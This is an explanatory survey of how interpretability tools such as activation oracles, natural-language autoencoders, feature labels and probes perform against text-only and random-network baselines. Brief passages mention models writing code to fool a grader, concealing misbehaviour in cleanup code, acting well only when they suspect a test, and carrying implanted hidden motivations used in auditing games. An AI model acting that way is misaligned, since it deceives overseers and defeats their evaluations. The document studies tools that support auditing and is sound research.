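| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored low despite generous marking. It inserts the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, and it is marked correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. Results varied by category. With Llama 3, LIT beat the text-only baseline by 7 points on athletes' positions and 8 on their sports, but lost by 13 on foods' countries of origin. Marking stopped after 20 tokens, which penalizes an untrained model that gives long answers, so the baseline may be a little too low.

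LIT never sees the text, so it must get the subject of each question from the activations. The table shows that answering these questions requires nothing beyond the text, so accuracy on them can't distinguish a tool that reads the target's knowledge from one that reads only the target's input.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the activations hold enough of the text for this to be possible. They trained a separate model to rebuild prompts from Llama 3's activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt prompts and the questions to an ordinary Llama 3 that received no activations. When the rebuilding model had the activations of every token, this method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With only one token's activation, the rebuilt prompts were worse, and the best version averaged about 0.3, below Patchscopes at 0.38. But Patchscopes had used many layers, and its average fell to about 0.1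 when they limited it to one.

So text inversion could account for LIT's scores. The experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way, since a verbalizer could use both the text and whatever the target added to it.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country, a sport, a board game, and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them.

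In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes attached to each name, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time with Llama 3, against 36% for the text-only baseline. The verbalizer was guessing from the names, though a researcher could easily take its score for evidence of what the target had learned. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target, LIT's score on countries fell to 3%. In a follow-up, the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target matched the original attributes better than the ones that target had learned.

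Patchscopes still got 24% of the sports and 27% of the board games right after the shuffle. Li and colleagues suggest this was luck, because there are few common sports and games and the method gets many attempts. In the last version, both the people and their attributes were fantasy inventions, and Patchscopes, LIT and the text-only baseline all scored 0 on all six attributes. A separate check confirmed that the target model had learned the facts.

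Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the fantasy world as well, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. This time it gave many right answers. They also ran the reverse case, where the verbalizer knew the fantasy world and the target did not. A faithful description should then score 0, or at most what chance allows. Averaged over the six attributes, the results were:

| | Target knows the facts | Target does not |
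|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The scores were no lower when the target knew nothing, so they are not evidence of the target's knowledge.

The failure to read the fantasy facts is less conclusive. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the target that had learned the facts got only 18–38% right, so the facts may have been hard for any method to find in those activations. Li and colleagues also tested only 8-billion-parameter models, mostly on question answering. Their results don't show whether a better-trained verbalizer would do better on a target's real behaviour.

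### CHIVE: predicting what an edit will do

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The team included developers of both activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, so it had no reason to want the tools to fail.

One of their examples concerns a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Google's Gemma 3 27B described randomNum(10, 2) as returning values from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b". Gemma had based its answers on the range suggested by the original names rather than on the arithmetic.

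CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) finds such cases automatically:

1. The target answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes/no question that detects each one.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the target gives 30 new responses and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
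4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as the answer key. They do not treat the agent's explanations as true, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

The test is a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 sees the transcript, the behaviour, its frequency and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim that it does counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims have some plausibility, since each describes an edit that the investigating agent had thought worth trying.

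A predictor with a tool can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a labelled sparse autoencoder. It may not change the prompt or the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result it has to predict. The test therefore excludes activation patching and covers only tools that read activations.

The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing at random gives 0.5. These are the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor:

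| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool did better than reading the transcript alone, and two made Gemini clearly worse. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call, Opus's score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They also found no gain when the target was Qwen3-8B, when they used all 4,433 claims from before quality filtering, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the instructions for each tool.

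A score of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them.

### Why the readings did not help

Opus did use the readings. Each tool changed Opus's verdict on 8–16% of the claims, sometimes for good reason. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a snippet of decompiled code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". Opus had to predict whether Gemma would still give that explanation if the surrounding decompiler output were removed. From the transcript alone, it put the probability at 0.25. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated the compiler phrase at token after token and never mentioned decompilers, so Opus raised its estimate to 0.72. Gemma did still give the explanation, apparently because it had memorised the association.

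In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions were plausible but misled Opus. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default setting of a different tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about listing famous streamers. Opus concluded that changing the default would make little difference and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behaviour.

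Karvonen, Ong and colleagues attribute the null result to descriptions that rarely stated the causal link between the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both, but the transcript usually showed both already, so the predictor still needed the link between them. A judge found that link stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Extending the search to every token of the transcript raised that only to 1.2%.

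The judge found weaker hints of the proposed link in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction improved the AUROC by 0.001. Without a stated link, Opus tended to decide that the edit would do nothing. With the autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

One possible explanation is that activations don't contain the causal relationship, in which case researchers would need the network's weights or circuits to find it. Another is that they do, but current tools, or the agents using them, fail to extract it. CHIVE's results don't show which is correct.

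### Discoveries that a model can guess

People often defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this defence on four case studies from the autoencoder paper. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led that paper's researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

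Karvonen, Ong and colleagues described each of the four behaviours, without its cause, to two older models that could not have read the autoencoder paper. They asked each model for its five best hypotheses, ten times per behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 included the published cause in its first three guesses in 38 of 40 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 36 of 40.

This is a high guessing baseline for discovery. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and one of the four findings, that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, repeated a published result about an earlier model. The causes may all still be correct. In the Russian case the researchers found the faulty data, which is far better evidence than either the autoencoder's description or a guess. But if a model can list the right hypothesis from a one-paragraph description, the harder job is picking it out from the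 wrong ones, which CHIVE tests.

### What the CHIVE test leaves out

In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues discuss what their result means for the company's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Most behaviours that CHIVE finds are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. System cards deal with more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. The researchers still consider a failure on simple, checkable cases a discouraging sign for harder ones.

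System cards also tend to make claims about beliefs, for example that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Such a claim isn't a prediction about an edited prompt, and detecting the belief could be useful in itself. But belief claims often imply a prediction. Learning that a model considered a forbidden shortcut legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have taken the shortcut if it had considered it illegitimate. The authors conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence" for now, and note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone reading only the transcript would have concluded.

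Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, gave a similar verdict in a comment on the forum version of the post. He considered the test fair and lowered his opinion of the tools, but he had expected them to help most with other kinds of problems. CHIVE can only include behaviours that someone can explain by editing a prompt, and he sees more promise for the tools where such edits are impractical. For example, a model may behave well only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to write a prompt that convincingly fakes a situation in which an AI could kill someone.

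Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. This pattern would be expected if Claude noticed the tests, but a verbalizer would also produce it by recovering the text and inferring from it that the problem looked like a test. A text-only baseline would help here too, by showing how often a reader of the transcripts has the same suspicion.

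### Where the tools did better

The best results for these tools come from models with an implanted secret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used versions of Gemma 2 9B that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, so it couldn't have learned the word in training, and the word wasn't in the text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best method that used only prompts.

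In Anthropic's auditing game, an AI auditor investigates a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation drives dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder found the motivation 12–15% of the time without access to the training data that implanted it. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

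These gains are real, and neither the text nor stereotypes easily explain them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest why they don't carry over to natural behaviour. Narrow training makes the secret show up as a concept absent from the prompt, so an auditor only has to look for whatever is out of place. The cause of natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so nothing stands out.

Even when a model has an implanted secret word, a description that mentions the word should be compared with descriptions of models that have other secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often descriptions of one model mention another model's secret word. This was rare for most words, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models with a different secret word. A correct mention of "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct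 mention of a word that rarely appears in other models' descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also have evidence from an intervention, which reading the text alone could not provide. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to Claude's activation at that point. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. So the description picked up something that affects the rhyme, although it also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

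The evidence on ordinary reasoning is mixed. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle activations from just before Qwen3-32B changed its mind, and asked it to choose the reason from four options. It was right 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. But with only 15 questions, the gap is about three answers. They also gave the target model the same words after either a complete or an incomplete puzzle, and asked the oracle whether information was missing. Its answer was the same in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests it was responding mainly to the words.

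Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some earlier tests underestimated the oracles. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, because it kept answering "No". Its relative preference for "Yes" was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle also did better with more activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with a single token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B itself, given the full text and the same question, did about as well as the oracle with 20 tokens and worse than the oracle with 50.

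That result favours the oracle over a text-only baseline on natural behaviour, but only the oracle was trained for the task. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same questions that reads the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and found similar performance, though they consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If the result held up, a trained text reader would work as well as an oracle for monitoring a model's reasoning, but oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or help audit a model that differs from the original.

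## Feature labels and probes that score well on untrained networks

For feature labels and probes, researchers can replace the text-only baseline with a random one, such as an arbitrary direction in the network's activations or a network with random weights.

### One neuron with several meanings

An early case involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what single neurons in its last layer respond to. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT and read the ones that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, these were questions about the meaning of songs, so it looked like a neuron for song titles. But the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most opened with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described characters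 pulling objects from a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two people looked for a shared pattern in the ten top sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons, and both found one in 80% of cases. For random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons, the figure was 82%. For sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, it was only 14%. The top sentences therefore did have something in common, but random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

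Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region. Whichever direction a researcher picks, the sentences furthest along it tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic. In another collection, different sentences lie furthest along that direction, so the topic is different. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

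Some directions kept their meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five levels of a neuron's activity and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred at each level. For 1.9% of neuron–word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily with activity in all four collections. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single collection and almost never in all four. Testing on several collections can therefore distinguish a stable meaning from one specific to a single collection, though it can't show whether BERT uses the neuron.

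### How a feature gets a label and a score

Language models now do most of this reading. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed a cheaper version for the features of sparse autoencoders:

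1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the network and the autoencoder, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model 40 snippets in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. The model writes a short label.
3. Give a language model the label and new snippets, without the recorded activity, and score its predictions.

In *simulation*, the original scoring method, the model predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. In *detection*, the model only identifies which snippets activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. For example, if the label is "words for going back", the model in detection judges whether the feature is active anywhere in "they were forced to retreat". In fuzzing,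 it should accept a mark on "retreat" and reject one on "forced".

Paulo and colleagues checked the scores against people's ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Scoring 100,000 features by fuzzing with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

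The choice of examples matters as much as the scoring method. Labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were precise but missed much of its weaker activity. A test that also uses only the strongest activations would hide this, much as the Quora questions hid the other meanings of neuron 221. Labels based on the full range of activity could instead be too vague.

Simulation, detection and fuzzing do not measure the feature's effect on the output. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-2 work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, warns that even high-scoring labels could fail on unfamiliar text, "since they are simply describing a correlation". Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

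*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that improves feature labels by trial and error. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label if it predicted the activations wrongly. It changed one label from expressions about technology and troubleshooting to informal French, which mainly activated the feature. When labels were ranked on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, a revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4.

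Those percentages should also be compared with chance, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence of improvement than the win rates. The agent can also test what happens when it strengthens a feature, but by default the result doesn't affect the ranking.

### Labels for random transformers

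Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the labelling procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each network:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
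| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Randomised, embeddings included | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | New random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

In the two randomised versions, the random weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. In the control, which is meant to fail, a word such as "small" gets a different vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder has no stable pattern to find.

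For each autoencoder, a Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not qualitatively change the results at the two sizes the researchers checked. On Pythia-1B, much smaller autoencoders with only four active features per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their labels scored about the same.

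Some of the labels for random networks were accurate. One feature was active on the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. Other labels were invented. In a fully random network, a feature active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" had a label describing people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that label might have credited the network with an abstract concept of authority, when the feature just detected a piece of a word.

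The fully random version has no trained weights, but it gives each token the same starting vector every time. The control has trained weights and lacks only that consistency. The label scores therefore depend on consistent vectors, which are enough for good scores in a large network, and training adds little to the average.

### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks mostly had features for single words, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*(*t*) is the share of the activity in a feature's top examples that falls on token *t*, the entropy is

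entropy = −Σ *p*(*t*) × log *p*(*t*)

A feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features track broader concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. The control had the highest entropy, with activity scattered over unrelated words, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning.

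The trained version of Pythia-6.9B had features that responded to many different words (high entropy) and still had labels that scored well. In the random versions, the more words a feature responded to, the worse its label tended to score. An average over 100 features hides this difference, because features that respond to a single word are easy to label and raise the average in both kinds of network.

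In small networks, label scores can differ between trained and random versions. Random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed in larger networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) compared trained and random single-layer transformers, and the scores separated them well. The random network also had many single-word features, for words such as "file" and "nature". Its other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.

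Chess is another exception. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied a network trained on written records of 16 million games. The records list moves without ever showing the board, so to know where the pieces are, the network has to keep track of them. This gives researchers an answer key of 768 statements, such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 pieces on each of 64 squares. They treat every feature as a detector for each statement and compute its F1 score:

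F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the statement is true when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the statement is true. A feature that is active in half of the positions where the knight is on f3, and in no others, has an F1 score of 0.67. An autoencoder's *coverage* is the best F1 score that any of its features reaches on each statement, averaged over the statements.

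The best of thousands of features can score well by chance, so this measure also needs a random baseline. According to Heap and colleagues, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained chess network than from a random one. They suggest that language differs from chess because individual words are rare and already carry meaning, whereas a useful chess concept may be common. It probably also helps that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues wrote down the statements in advance, so a feature that merely recognised a piece of the move record could not get credit from a label that overstated what it detected. However, the test can miss any concept they did not think of.

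### Random parts inside the autoencoder

The network can also stay fully trained while part of the autoencoder is random. An autoencoder has two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

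- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors can move, but their cosine similarity to their starting values must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

These are the results for one type of autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time:

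| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the probing score, the researchers pick the one feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and train a classifier on that feature alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. For editing, they swap feature values to try to make the network place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

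Averaged over 200 features, the label score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Guessing would again give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the standard tests doesn't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

The comparison is less damaging than the headline figures suggest, because those figures use the best restricted version for each test. The frozen decoder comes closest to full training on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but no single version matches full training on every test. Across two networks, three layers and several versions, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

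The label scores are the weakest part of the case because they depend on when a feature is active. The encoder controls this, and in the soft-frozen version the encoder learns freely. The frozen encoder is the relevant null for labels, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 with it, so fixing the activity patterns at random made labels much worse.

The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name implies. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that a given true feature has a similarity of 0.8 or more to any of the random starting vectors, but the trained vectors could still partly match it. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of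 only about 0.31 to a direction at right angles, the editing score was still 0.68. Most of the editing performance therefore survives with nearly random directions.

In the editing test, an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves every other fact intact. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor by that standard. In a later layer of the same network, the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51 and the restricted versions scored 0.49 to 0.51, so the tie between them provides little evidence about feature learning.

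In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues avoided these difficulties by building artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more frequent than others, with about 20 active at once. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the directions it learns are wrong.

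### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested so many places that some passed by chance.

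The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT whose weights are all random, using 300 sentences from film reviews and averaging the activations for each sentence. The analysis then breaks each layer's activations into their main patterns of variation and checks whether each pattern correlates with the reviewer's opinion. Several correlations pass the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, but about five in every 100 tests of unrelated quantities pass it by chance. A multiple-comparison correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, would be expected to remove these results.

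A correction helps less with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. On the random BERT, a probe predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance. In larger experiments, probes can beat chance by a wide margin on both trained and random networks, and stricter thresholds don't eliminate such results.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with chance. Researchers train the same probe on *B* random networks and compute

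*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, a result passes at the 5% level only if at most four of them score as well as the trained one. The same test works for any method that produces a score. Researchers have already run similar tests that compare circuits with random circuits. Such tests are needed beyond circuits too, because other researchers have matched algorithms to random networks.

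*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of the test, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M:** the final layers beat the random networks clearly, by about 25 standard deviations.

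The sentiment result shows that scoring better than guessing was weak evidence, even by a margin that looked impressive. It doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

The finding about locations held up in the comparison with random networks. The random networks in this trial kept Pythia's trained embeddings, from which a probe could already predict latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Passing those embeddings through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, so the trained layers do add geographical structure, but much of what a probe reads from them was already in the embeddings.

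### Structure that was already in the text

A reasonable reply to all of these comparisons is that a random network still passes on the structure of its input. An autoencoder that finds a feature for "small" in such a network has found something real, and the label is correct.

Heap and colleagues show why with a simplified model. Suppose an input *x* combines a few active concepts out of many. The list *z* records how active each concept is, with mostly zeros, and the matrix *D* holds a direction for each concept:

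*x* = *Dz* + noise

A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The directions have changed, but the list *z* is the same, so an autoencoder may be able to recover the same concepts from the output. Real layers also contain steps other than simple multiplication, but in simulations with small random MLPs, the structure appeared to survive them. The random MLPs may also have created some structure, because their outputs were fairly easy to rebuild from a few features even when the input was pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating structure matters more in random transformers.

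The reply is right about the labels, but if "small" is a correct label in a random network, then a correct label doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the network computes anything with it. A correct label is enough for some purposes, so someone who only wants to find texts containing a given word can use a single-word feature from any network. But a mechanistic claim needs evidence beyond a high label score.

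A feature may be useful to a trained network even if its label scores no better than labels for a random network's features. A trained network also has to distinguish between words, and it may rely heavily on a feature for "small". The equal scores only mean that the label score isn't evidence of that reliance.

Which null to use depends on the claim. The test on locations kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, which shows what those layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have made geographic information already in them look like something the later layers added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other nulls, such as resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint. Several of them take no more compute than running the network once.

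None of these nulls shows whether the network uses a feature. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring, which strengthens a feature while the network generates text and measures whether another model then assigns the feature's label a higher probability. At equal strength, features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from a random one. One feature of Gemma 2 9B made the network produce words associated with reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on intervention scoring than features with high ones, so researchers who discard features with poor labels may lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

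## Patching a direction the model does not use

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. When the feature is a direction in the network's activations, they can use subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. But the output can change as expected even if the network doesn't normally use the direction.

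### Finding and swapping a direction

Let *v* be a direction of length 1, *a* the activation on the original input, and *a*′ the activation on another input. The product *v*·*a* measures how far *a* extends along *v*, and the patch is

patched *a* = *a* + (*v*·*a*′ − *v*·*a*) × *v*

Researchers rarely know in advance which direction to try, so distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for instance that GPT-2 small stores which of two names came first. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts *v* so that the outputs after each swap match the hypothesis as often as possible. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Because DAS looks for any direction that makes the hypothesis succeed, it can also find support for a wrong hypothesis.

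### A patch that succeeds by another route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The output equals *x*, which comes entirely from the third coordinate. Replacing that coordinate with its value from another input *x*′ changes the output to *x*′, as expected.

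Now take the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third coordinate:

*v*·*h* = *x*/√2 and *v*·*h*′ = *x*′/√2

change = ((*x*′ − *x*)/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = ((*x*′ − *x*)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, 0)

patched *h* = ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

output = 2 × (*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′

With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 5. The patch works for every pair of inputs, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. But the third coordinate still holds the old input, 1. The patch adds the other 4 to the output through the second coordinate, which is always 0 when the network runs normally.

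Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *disconnected*. It differs between inputs, but changing it never affects the output. The second is *dormant*: it doesn't differ between inputs, but would affect the output if it changed. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching the mixed direction does, because the difference in the disconnected coordinate then changes the value of the dormant one.

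### The name-order signal in GPT-2 small

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers mainly by position, signalling whether to avoid the first or the second name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal in two places between the two groups of heads. They searched the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and inside layer 8's MLP, which contributes little to the task according to the original IOI paper.

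They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John…" and "Then, John and Mary…", so a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They trained each direction on two sentence templates and tested it on a third, with new names, objects and places.

They then split each direction into two parts. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small multiplies 3,072 internal values by a matrix to get 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activity cannot affect anything later. The part of a direction that lies in those dimensions is disconnected, and the rest is connected. If the connected part normally carries the signal, patching along it alone should work about as well as patching along the whole direction. If the connected part is dormant, most of the effect should disappear.

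Every direction in the residual stream connects to something later in the model, so Makelov and colleagues counted part of a direction as disconnected if it did not affect where the three Name Movers attend.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
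| MLP: disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

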